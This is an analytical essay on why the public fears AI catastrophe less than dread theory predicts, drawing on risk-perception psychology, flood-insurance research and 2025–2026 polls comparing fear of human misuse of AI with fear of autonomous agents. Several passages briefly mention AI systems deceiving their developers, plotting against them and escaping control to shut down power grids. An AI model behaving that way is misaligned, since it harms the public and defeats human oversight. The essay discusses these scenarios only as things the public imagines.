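The much deadlier Chernobyl accident in 1986 changed how people saw nuclear power in a less obvious way. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, compared a small survey from just before the accident with one from just after it. Perceived severity fell, perhaps because some people had imagined that a reactor accident would be even worse. But dread of nuclear power rose along with the sense that people knew about its risks, so learning more about a hazard doesn't always make it less frightening.

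The longer-term pattern is similar. Nuclear power ranked close to the top of the 30 items on unknown risk in 1978 and had fallen to tenth by 2013. But Fox-Glassman and Weber found that it still stood out on dread, and that only handguns had a higher average score for perceived risk.

### What people think of AI on the same scales

AI catastrophe should score high on both factors. It has the qualities that make up dread, it would be new, and scientists disagree about how it might happen. *High impact low probability events* describes rare, severe events as high in both dread and unknown risk, and says that people find them highly threatening. On this theory, AI catastrophe should be close to the top of any list of fears, and even the tie in the Bryson Gillette survey falls short of that.

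But this assumes that ordinary people would give AI catastrophe the same ratings, and no published study seems to have asked them to rate both it and concentrated power on these scales. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, hardly appeared in the empirical ones. Most researchers asked about AI in general or about particular uses, such as healthcare and policing. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, for example, applies the psychometric approach to self-driving vehicles.

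Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, come closest. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards from 1 to 7. The last column shows whether the people who dreaded a hazard more also thought it riskier:

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown risk | Correlation of dread with perceived risk |
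|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 |

Generative AI was by far the least known of the seven. People dreaded it slightly more than phishing but rated its risk more than two points lower, so dread can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that phishing is a crime, while many of these workers find generative AI useful. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which perceived usefulness shaped people's overall view of AI more than fear of harm did.

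This study provides little evidence about how people view AI catastrophe, because participants read a definition of generative AI as software that produces text, images and videos, with ChatGPT as an example. Someone who gave generative AI a middling score for fatality may have been thinking about bad medical advice, and might give the highest possible score to an AI that escapes human control.

A much larger American study links worry about AI to other worries, but it doesn't measure dread. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 adults to group people by their answers to nine questions about AI. They put 29% in a group they call "Extreme Alarm". The groups more concerned about AI also considered speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers in their community more serious. Some people may worry more about everything,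 which fits Travis M.'s finding that people who rated one AI concern higher tended to rate the others higher too. But a general tendency to worry can't explain the gap in YouGov's polls, because it would raise concern about both risks.

### Hiroshima and the Terminator

The gap may exist because people already associated nuclear power with a real disaster. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. A power station can't explode like an atomic bomb, but people had seen what nuclear energy could do to a city. Most people know AI catastrophe only from fiction, such as the killer robots in the *Terminator* films.

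Some evidence suggests that images and associations matter. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and didn't know which technology they were for. The name seems to put people off. Hussain and colleagues found that the nine psychometric scales explained 82% of the variation in average perceived risk across their 1,004 hazards. Adding data on the words people associate with each hazard raised the figure to 91%, so the associations contain information about people's fears that the scales miss.

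Polls on threats to humanity only partly fit this explanation. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in Britain about such threats, 42% mentioned nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and far fewer mentioned AI. But climate change came first, at 58%, although it has no single image as powerful as Hiroshima. People have seen plenty of floods and fires, and news reports often link them to the climate. Perhaps people's worry about a hazard depends more on visible evidence than on one famous disaster.

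AI has less visible evidence of this kind. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in an AI's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed problems that begin with developers' choices, such as how a company collects its data. In many accounts of AI catastrophe, the crucial mistakes also happen during development, where the public can't see them.

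Fiction can also become more persuasive after a real event. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up of safety problems at a nuclear plant, opened 12 days before the Three Mile Island accident. Until a similar accident happens with AI, the *Terminator* films may instead make the danger seem fictional.

### Dread needs a believable threat

A second explanation is that people dread only what they think could really happen. An alien invasion, for example, would be involuntary, uncontrollable, fatal and entirely new, so it should score very high on both factors. Yet only a quarter of Americans were concerned about it in YouGov's 2023 poll, presumably because most don't expect one.

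The nine scales miss this because none measures how likely people think a disaster is. Even on the fatality scale, people rate how likely death would be *if* a mishap happened. This mattered less for the original 30 items, because nobody doubted that handguns, cars and reactors existed. With AI, some people doubt that the dangerous version will ever be built. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* cautions that people may not see AI as a hazard at all.

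Unlike dread, belief can change quickly when people hear an argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed most among people who had known least about the subject. The general public might react differently, because this audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and already gave high estimates before it began.

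I think this is the most convincing of these explanations because it fits both the aliens and the tie in the Bryson Gillette survey, whose description of superhuman AI may have made the threat easier to believe. But it can't be the full explanation, because people feared a nuclear disaster even though experts in the 1970s considered one very unlikely. The public may not have believed the official odds. People also tend to neglect rare disasters they can't remember, as the history of flood insurance shows, so the fear of nuclear power may be the exception that needs explaining.

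### Concentrated power is already familiar

A third explanation is that people already know examples of concentrated power. Americans learn at school about Standard Oil, the monopoly that the Supreme Court broke up in 1911, and about the dictatorships of the twentieth century. They also know that governments and companies can monitor what they do online. Their worry also depends on how much they trust the people in charge.

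Familiarity may make such a threat seem more serious. In the 2013 replication, average perceived risk rose with dread but fell, by about the same amount, as hazards became more unknown. If that pattern applied to AI, dread would raise the perceived risk of a machine takeover, but unfamiliarity would lower it. A dictatorship that used AI would be both frightening and familiar, so people would see it as the greater risk.

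I wouldn't put much weight on that result. The items that scored high on unknown risk included food colouring and preservatives, which people considered unlikely to kill anyone. These items may have seemed safer because they were mild rather than because they were poorly understood. Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed the nine scales separately and found that newer hazards seemed riskier, but hazards less well known to the people exposed seemed safer. In the Italian study, people who rated generative AI as more unknown considered it about as risky as everyone else did.

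Familiarity might also matter less than the dread that concentrated power can itself evoke. People don't choose to live under a dictator, can't easily escape, and may be killed. That would explain why participants in the Travis M. study worried more about authoritarian control than about monopoly, even though both are familiar. In that case dread theory could be correct, and the mistake would be to assume that only AI catastrophe evokes dread.

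### What averages hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, the best-known critic of the psychometric approach, argued that it looks much more successful than it is because researchers analyse averages. Dread and the other qualities explain most of the variation in hazards' average ratings but, by Sjöberg's estimate, only about a fifth of the variation in individual people's judgements.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two people rate nuclear power and bicycles for dread and for risk:

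| | Nuclear power: dread | Nuclear power: risk | Bicycles: dread | Bicycles: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

For each hazard, the person who feels more dread sees *less* risk, even though average dread and average perceived risk match perfectly across hazards. The averages alone make dread seem to explain everything about perceived risk. But Anna, who dreads nuclear power more than Ben does, thinks it is less risky, so anyone who used their dread to guess which of them sees more risk would guess wrong.

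The same problem appears in real data, in a less extreme form. In the 2013 replication, the two factors explained 60% of the variation in average perceived risk. Carbone and colleagues analysed the Italian workers as individuals and found that dread explained between 7% and 22% of the variation, depending on the hazard, with generative AI at the top of that range. The two studies used different hazards and questions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the direction Sjöberg would expect.

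Defenders of the approach can reply that it was meant to explain why people fear some hazards more than others, and that averages are suitable for that purpose. The replication partly supports them. After 35 years, and with a more varied group of people, the order of the 30 hazards by perceived risk correlated at 0.83 with the original order. But Fox-Glassman and Weber also used averages, so their study can't answer Sjöberg's objection, and they acknowledge that averaging probably makes individuals' judgements look more consistent than they are.

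Sjöberg's criticism doesn't solve the puzzle about AI, because YouGov's gap is also a difference between averages, and the psychometric approach is best at explaining why the public as a whole fears one thing more than another. But even for averages, dread and unknown risk left 40% of the variation unexplained, so a hazard could easily sound dreadful and still worry fewer people than the theory predicts.

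## Flood insurance and disasters nobody remembers

Many people feared a nuclear disaster before they had ever seen one, but they ignore many other rare disasters. Floods are a well-studied example. The US government sets flood insurance prices and publishes maps of where floods are likely, yet many homeowners in danger don't buy a policy. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites an official estimate that only 17% of the residents whom Hurricane Harvey affected most had flood insurance. If people treat AI catastrophe like a flood, that could explain why it worries them less than theories of dread predict.

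### Ignoring unlikely losses

In the 1970s, the economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. About half had insurance against the local hazard. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) reports that many of the homeowners knew little about the insurance on offer, how likely a disaster was, or how much damage it might do.

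Many of the uninsured homeowners expected no federal aid, so counting on a government rescue can't explain why they went without insurance. Even people with firm views about the likely losses and the price of a policy often made choices that standard economic theory didn't predict. In that theory, people who dislike risk should be especially keen to insure against rare losses that would ruin them.

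*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) tested this in the laboratory, where people knew the exact odds. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 25% chance of losing $4,000 both carry an average loss of $1,000, so $1,000 is a fair price for insuring against either. The theory predicts that a cautious person will be keener to insure against the $100,000 loss. In the experiments, people bought more insurance against smaller, more likely losses. The pattern also appeared in a five-hour computer game in which participants ran a farm, chose their crops and insurance each year, and were paid according to how well the farm did.

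Slovic and colleagues discuss two explanations. People may ignore any danger whose probability falls below some threshold. Alternatively, each extra dollar lost may hurt less than the one before. Losing $100,000 would then feel less than 100 times as bad as losing $1,000, and going uninsured would seem better than paying the premium. Participants' comments on their choices fit the threshold explanation better, because they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards at all. Kunreuther and Slovic find this understandable, since people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and couldn't live productively if they worried about every remote danger. However, the pattern may depend on how the odds are worded. Theil, an insurance researcher, later studied different ways of stating the probabilities and got contrasting results.

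A threshold like this could produce the gap in YouGov's polls. People can already see that technology companies are powerful, so concentrated power resembles the likely losses people insure against, while extinction resembles the unlikely ones they ignore. The comparison works less well for a permanent AI dictatorship, which would also be a rare and extreme event.

### How long a flood stays in mind

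People buy more insurance after a flood, but the increase doesn't last. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) examines 643 large floods in the United States between 1990 and 2007. The number of policies per person in a flooded town rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its earlier level a year later. The effect then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero.

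Neither the price of insurance nor the danger of flooding changed much after a flood. People had good reason to revise their estimates of the risk after Three Mile Island, because they had little experience of reactor accidents. A new flood adds much less information, because most American towns have decades of flood records. Homeowners also reacted about equally to more and less costly floods. In towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded town, insurance purchases rose by about a third as much as in the flooded towns, whether or not the two places had similar flood histories.

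Gallagher suggests that residents forget past floods, or that newcomers, who know only the floods they have lived through, replace them. The evidence on newcomers is mixed. A flood's effect on insurance take-up faded faster in growing towns than in shrinking ones, but there was no clear difference in response between counties where many people moved in and counties where few did.

Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed individual policies to see how long people kept them. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and in 2006 the total number of policies grew by 14.3%, at least three times as fast as in earlier years. The table compares policies that people first bought in 2001 with those they first bought in 2006:

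| Years after purchase | Still in force, bought in 2001 | Still in force, bought in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 49% | 59% |
| 3 | 39% | 48% |
| 5 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 20% | – |

People who bought policies in 2006 kept them somewhat longer, but more than half had dropped them within three years. Moving house explains only some of these lapses, because Americans typically stayed in one home for five or six years but kept a new flood policy for only two to four.

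People who had a small claim in the first year kept their insurance longer than people with no claim, perhaps because they felt they had got something for their money. People with very large such claims dropped it sooner. Some may have left a ruined house, and others may have thought a second flood was unlikely so soon after the first.

Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose multi-year flood insurance contracts attached to the house, so that protection continues after the owner's attention fades. A law can likewise keep protecting a whole country after public attention fades, as the American drug law of 1962 did. If public concern about AI rises and falls like demand for flood insurance, the best time to pass rules would be the years just after an accident.

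But rules can also go unenforced. Federal law already requires many homeowners in high-risk areas to have flood insurance. After a 1998 flood in Vermont, officials found that 84% of the affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had none, though 45% of those uninsured homeowners were required to have it. Banks often check for insurance when they issue a mortgage but don't check whether the owner renews it.

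### A 1% chance every year

The way officials describe floods may make them easier to ignore. A homeowner who hears that there is a 1% chance of a flood this year may decide not to buy insurance, even though they may live in the house for decades.

The chance of getting through one year without a flood is 99%, or 0.99. The chance of getting through 30 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, which is about 0.74. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood during a typical mortgage. The same method gives these figures for other periods:

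| Period | Chance of at least one flood |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.003% |
| 1 year | 1% |
| 10 years | 10% |
| 25 years | 22% |
| 30 years | 26% |
| 50 years | 39% |

In the 1970s, Kunreuther and Slovic found that people in the laboratory were more willing to insure when they considered a longer period. Chaudhry and colleagues later ran six high-stakes experiments in which people chose between a certain small loss, like an insurance premium, and the risk of a larger one. Participants chose the certain loss more often when they saw the chance of the larger loss over a longer period.

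Earlier studies had found that people come to rely on their own experience instead of the stated odds, so this effect might have faded once people had made the choice repeatedly and seen the results. It stayed the same size. But very long periods were less useful because people became less sensitive to the size of the probability. A 26% chance over 200 years, for example, is a much smaller yearly risk than a 26% chance over 30.

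People who warn about AI could use the same method, presenting an estimated 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe as a 3% chance over 30 years. This calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is reasonable for many floods but a poor assumption for AI. More capable systems could raise the chance, and better safeguards could lower it.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

Psychologists have also found that people give small probabilities too *much* weight, which seems to contradict the research on insurance. Part of the explanation is that people tend to overweight small probabilities they read about and underweight those they learn from experience.

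In one problem from *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004), participants could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Some participants read these odds. Others weren't told the odds, but could press two buttons to see sample results as often as they liked before making a choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by sampling.

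Many people in the second group had probably never seen the large loss. Participants typically drew about 15 samples in total, seven or eight from each button, and seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an event that happens one time in ten. Critics argue that such unlucky samples explain the whole difference, but Barron and Ursino (2013) present further evidence that people underweight rare events even when their samples are accurate.

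Doctors and parents can disagree about vaccines for this reason. A parent might read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever after a particular vaccine, while a doctor who has given it many times remembers hardly any problems.

Some of the contradiction remains, because participants in the 1977 insurance experiments also read the odds and still neglected rare losses. People may ignore a small probability or exaggerate it, depending on whether it gets their attention. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues mention an experiment in which many people offered nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, apparently because they thought it too improbable to matter.

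People know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, because nobody has experienced one, but many people have used AI itself. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use AI every week. Each time, they get a recipe or a draft email and nothing terrible happens. If they treat AI like the buttons in the experiment, this will gradually persuade them that it is safe.

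A few safe years are only weak evidence about a small risk. Three years would pass without a catastrophe 97% of the time if the annual risk were 1%, and 99.7% of the time if it were 0.1%, so three uneventful years barely help anyone tell which figure is closer to the truth. They are even less informative about future systems with abilities that today's chatbots lack. People who survive a flood can buy insurance before the next one, but an extinction would leave no survivors to learn from it.

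This account predicts that people will worry less as they get used to AI, but the polling doesn't clearly support that. When YouGov surveyed Britons in December 2025, 34% used AI frequently, yet 75% were concerned that it could threaten humanity. In the United States, concern about extinction rose between March 2025 and the following spring, as people gained more experience with AI. News about AI may have outweighed the effect of using it safely, or people may not think of a chatbot as evidence about extinction.

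### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Politicians face a problem similar to that of insurance agents. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of American presidential elections, county by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

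A president who sends aid to a flooded town can visit the people who receive it. If a new flood wall keeps the town dry, many residents will never know they needed it. A politician who prevented an AI catastrophe through regulation would have even less to show, because opponents could say it was never going to happen. The regulated companies, however, would notice the cost immediately. A politician who cares mainly about re-election therefore has a reason to wait for an accident before acting.

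Voters may still want the government to prepare. In 2023, YouGov found that 64% of Britons wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI, up 37 points since 2016. Almost as many, 62%, wanted plans for meteorites. But these are stated opinions, and people can tell a pollster that the government should have a plan without giving anything up for it. Healy and Malhotra looked at votes, which are a better measure of salience. Their result may be too pessimistic for AI laws, since a public fight with technology companies would attract more attention than a flood wall does.

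### What people say about AI extinction

If the flood account is right, people who dismiss AI extinction should say that it is too remote to bother with. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most Americans in an early survey agreed with it (59%), and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a further survey, in which 342 people who disagreed explained why. Researchers sorted their answers by theme, and one answer could count under several:

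| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The answers partly fit these explanations. People who judged AI by their own experience would say "not yet", and one respondent pointed out that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. The most common reason resembles the finite reservoir of concern, because many of these people were already worried about climate change or war. But the statement compared AI with nuclear war and pandemics, which made it easy to object that those were worse. Some respondents might still support rules on AI.

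Other answers had little to do with neglecting small probabilities. People who thought programmers would always control AI, or that it couldn't be dangerous without emotions, had a theory about how AI works. A longer period wouldn't change their minds, though a good argument might. One respondent thought governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger than AI acting on its own, which is the comparison behind the gap in YouGov's polls.

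The sample was small and didn't represent the country, and people's explanations of their own opinions aren't always accurate. AI has also improved so much since 2023 that fewer people might now say "not yet".

Open-ended questions instead test whether people think of AI at all. Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things they considered most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years (*British Public Perception of Existential Risks*, 2024). Only 9% mentioned AI, while 37% mentioned pandemics, and most respondents had recently lived through one. When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% chose AI. Rethink Priorities point out that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or may worry that writing it down will look silly.

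But memory can't explain all of these answers. A quarter of respondents named asteroids, solar flares or other cosmic events, although nobody alive has seen one kill large numbers of people. People may name these events because they can picture them and believe that something similar has happened before, as with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published during the AI Safety Summit of 2023, found that when AI came up, half of people in Britain thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society, and 18% of the risk to humanity's survival.

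On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Lists of worries and first thoughts about AI don't show whether people believe this could happen. Combined with a question about concern, YouGov's wording could separate two groups that most polls mix together. People who call extinction realistic but aren't worried may be neglecting a rare risk, like homeowners who know about floods but don't buy insurance, while people who call it unrealistic don't believe the warning. However, one person might call a 1% chance "realistic", while another might use the word only for a 50% chance.

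### Nobody has a flood map for AI

Researchers know roughly how often floods happen, so they can say that homeowners neglect the risk. Engineers have mapped the danger down to individual properties, and Gallagher could study hundreds of floods. But the highest forecast that Saeri and colleagues cite for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the lowest, and there have been no AI catastrophes to show which is more accurate. A person who isn't worried about AI could be making the same mistake as an uninsured homeowner, or could have considered the arguments and concluded that the risk is tiny.

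A homeowner who worries about floods can buy insurance without anyone else's agreement, but no household can buy its own protection against human extinction. A person who worries about AI catastrophe has to persuade other people to support a law, and may stop thinking about the danger because one person seems able to do so little.

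## The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026: fear of people or of machines

YouGov and Bryson Gillette asked Americans to rate each risk of AI separately, while Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll asked them to choose between two. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about harm from autonomous AI agents, which act without step-by-step human direction. This gap resembles the one in YouGov's polls, but "humans using AI" covers many more people than the heads of powerful companies and governments. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were also concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

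### What Quinnipiac asked

The poll reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly dialled landline and mobile numbers, so its results don't depend on people who have signed up to take surveys, as YouGov's do. These were the main answers:

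| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Greater concern | Humans using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33%, no opinion 12%, no harm to humanity (volunteered) 2% |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
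| Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

The 73% is much higher than the 45% YouGov found concerned about extinction that spring. Concern did rise that September, but the wording also differed. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, and Quinnipiac about AI that "could potentially" threaten survival. Maria, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, could easily say she was concerned about a potential threat. YouGov also offers a "not sure" option, which 15% chose in March 2025, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on survival.

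Many people who worry about human survival must have people in mind as well as machines. In the poll, 73% of adults were concerned about survival, but only 33% named autonomous agents as their greater worry. Even if those two groups overlapped completely, at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival and did not name agents as their greater worry.

Quinnipiac's question avoids one weakness of the YouGov comparison, which set a fairly mild form of concentrated power against the end of the human race. Quinnipiac used the same phrase, harm to humanity, for both humans and AI agents. The interviews also followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which should have made agents more frightening than usual. Humans still led by 19 points, far too large a lead to be due to chance.

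But respondents may have pictured different degrees of harm. People already use AI for fraud and fake videos, which some respondents could count as harm to humanity, while harm from autonomous agents probably brings to mind something larger and further off. If so, much of the lead could reflect how likely each harm seemed, as could the gap in YouGov's polls.

### Which humans people have in mind

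A respondent who chose humans could have been thinking of very different events:

| What the respondent imagines | Answer | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| A president uses AI to stay in power for good | Humans | Concentrated power |
| Terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus | Humans | Catastrophe, through misuse |
| Criminals use AI to copy a relative's voice and ask for money | Humans | Neither |
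| AI agents escape control and shut down power grids | Agents | Catastrophe, through loss of control |

Some of the 52% fear a catastrophe that a person starts, so the figure doesn't estimate how many people fear concentrated power more than catastrophe. If a criminal releases an AI agent and it does far more damage than the criminal intended, both answers seem right. Such cases may be why 12% had no opinion.

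Fear of misuse is common. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously within a few years, for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Of these, 63% said yes and 17% said no. The question combined very different dangers, though, so a person who worried only about blackmail would also have said yes.

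In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans thought that AI companies and developers were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, and 71% thought that the companies were also trying to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must have believed both.

Suspicion looks less widespread when people can choose a more innocent explanation. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, asked about a White House dinner for the industry's leaders. Respondents could say that such events gave companies undue influence over policymakers or that they let policymakers hear the industry's concerns, and 42% chose undue influence.

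Views of government use of AI depend on the use. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found that 51% opposed the military using AI to choose targets and 36% supported it. The public split almost evenly on military surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against. Surveillance is one of the main tools a would-be dictator would want, so many people evidently don't see it as a step towards dictatorship when their own military does it. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports another survey in which more people disapproved than approved of every government use of AI. However, that survey was about multi-billion-dollar contracts for large technology companies, which many voters may dislike for other reasons.

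A pollster could separate these fears by dividing "humans" into criminals and terrorists, companies, the respondent's own government, and foreign governments. Only the answers about companies and governments would help much in measuring fear of concentrated power, and the question would still have to mention lasting control.

### Harm that somebody intends

People may also fear human misuse more because they judge intended harm to be worse. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, gave participants a story about a chief executive whose poor investment cost employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a bad investment on purpose, so that the staff would work harder in future. Others read that he had misjudged it. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants thought he had done more damage when he had meant to.

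Ames and Fiske then tested whether people overestimate harm when they think it was intentional. Participants saw a series of costs from a water shortage and estimated the total. Those who read that a man had deliberately caused the shortage gave higher estimates than the others, even when they could earn money for accuracy. Statistically, the desire to blame someone accounted for the effect.

For AI, this suggests that people would see 10,000 deaths from a terrorist's AI-designed poison as worse than 10,000 deaths from a faulty AI system at a waterworks, and would be more willing to pay to prevent the poisoning.

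The experiments only partly match Quinnipiac's question. Ames and Fiske asked about harm that had already happened, whereas Quinnipiac asked about future harm, so its respondents also had to judge how likely the harm was. Respondents also may not think of an AI agent as a faulty machine. In many accounts of AI takeover, the system deceives its developers and plans against them. People who picture that may think the AI intends the harm, in which case intent gives them no reason to fear humans more.

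### Betrayal by a protector

People react especially badly when something that should protect them hurts them instead. Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in *Betrayal aversion*, found that participants assigned harsher punishment for a crime when the offender had a duty to prevent that kind of harm. They then offered people a choice between two car air bags:

| | Air bag A | Air bag B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying in a serious crash | 2% | 1% |
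| Extra chance that the air bag itself kills the driver | None | 0.01% |
| Deaths in 10,000 serious crashes | 200 | 101 |

Most people preferred air bag A, even though almost twice as many drivers would die with it. When Koehler and Gershoff replaced the risk from the air bag with an equally small risk that involved no betrayal, most people preferred the safer option. The pattern was similar for smoke alarms and vaccines.

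A government that turned AI against its own citizens would betray them in this sense, and so would a company that promised to build AI for everyone's benefit and then used it to take control. Betrayal could therefore make concentrated power more frightening than its probability and harm alone would suggest. It explains less of the fear of terrorists and criminals, because nobody expects them to offer protection.

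But an air bag is a machine, and if people can feel betrayed by one, they could also feel betrayed by an AI assistant they had relied on for years, or by an AI system a company had installed to watch for dangerous behaviour in other AI. Betrayal explains Quinnipiac's result only if people expect more loyalty from leaders than from software. It isn't obvious that they do, given how little they trust the leaders of AI companies.

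### Why trust is easy to lose

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, asked roughly 100 students to imagine 45 news items about a large nuclear power plant near their homes. Some items were meant to raise trust in the plant's managers, such as a year without reported safety problems. Others were meant to lower it, such as the discovery that officials had falsified records. Students rated how strongly each item would affect their trust, and they generally rated the effect of bad news much higher than that of good news.

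One reason is that bad news is usually a definite event, while good news is often that nothing happened. Slovic also argued that people find sources of bad news more believable, and that people who distrust a plant remain distrustful because they avoid the contact that might change their minds. The only item of good news that had a strong effect described a board of local residents with the legal power to close the plant.

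Recent polling on AI shows a mostly modest loss of trust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen gradually over the previous two years and was still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. It fell more sharply among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and 41% of them had no trust at all.

Trust also matters more for hazards that people know little about. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked students about 25 hazards. Students who trusted the authorities in charge saw much less risk and more benefit in unfamiliar hazards, but trust made no significant difference for well-known ones. People who know how a bicycle can hurt them don't need to rely on officials to judge the risk, but few people can judge the safety of a nuclear plant for themselves.

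Advanced AI should belong in the same category as nuclear plants. Gallup found that 70% of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, but in the Bryson Gillette survey fewer than half knew that AI could already deceive people. Many people don't know the industry's leaders either. When Tech Oversight asked for opinions of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, 44% had none. Later that year, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in AI company leaders. Much of that must be distrust of a type of person, such as the technology billionaire, rather than a response to anything a particular leader has done.

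Research by Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth on pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweeteners suggests that when people can't judge an expert's work, they base their trust on whether the people in charge seem to share their values. This could put AI companies at a disadvantage, however good their engineering is. In the CBS News poll, 78% thought the companies were encouraging AI's use to replace human workers. Someone who cares most about jobs is unlikely to feel that such companies share their values, and may then doubt the companies' safety claims too.

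### Whom Americans trust on AI

Low trust extends to AI itself. The table combines results from Quinnipiac, Gallup and YouGov (2026) with a Pew Research Center survey from October 2024. The questions differ, so small differences between rows mean little:

| Subject of the question | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | 24% |
| Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% |
| AI, to make ethical decisions | 23% |
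| Scientists, to act in the public's best interests | 76% |

Americans distrust AI's ethical judgement about as much as they distrust the people who build it, so greater trust in machines can't explain why more of them fear humans. They trust scientists far more, but Pew asked about scientists in general, and an AI researcher with company shares might not get the same trust. When Bryson Gillette asked who should make decisions about advanced AI, respondents preferred scientific bodies and regulators, and technology companies came fourth.

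The public has less confidence in actual governments than in regulators in the abstract. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, five points more than a year earlier. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities of every age and education level doubted government policy would work, though Republicans were divided.

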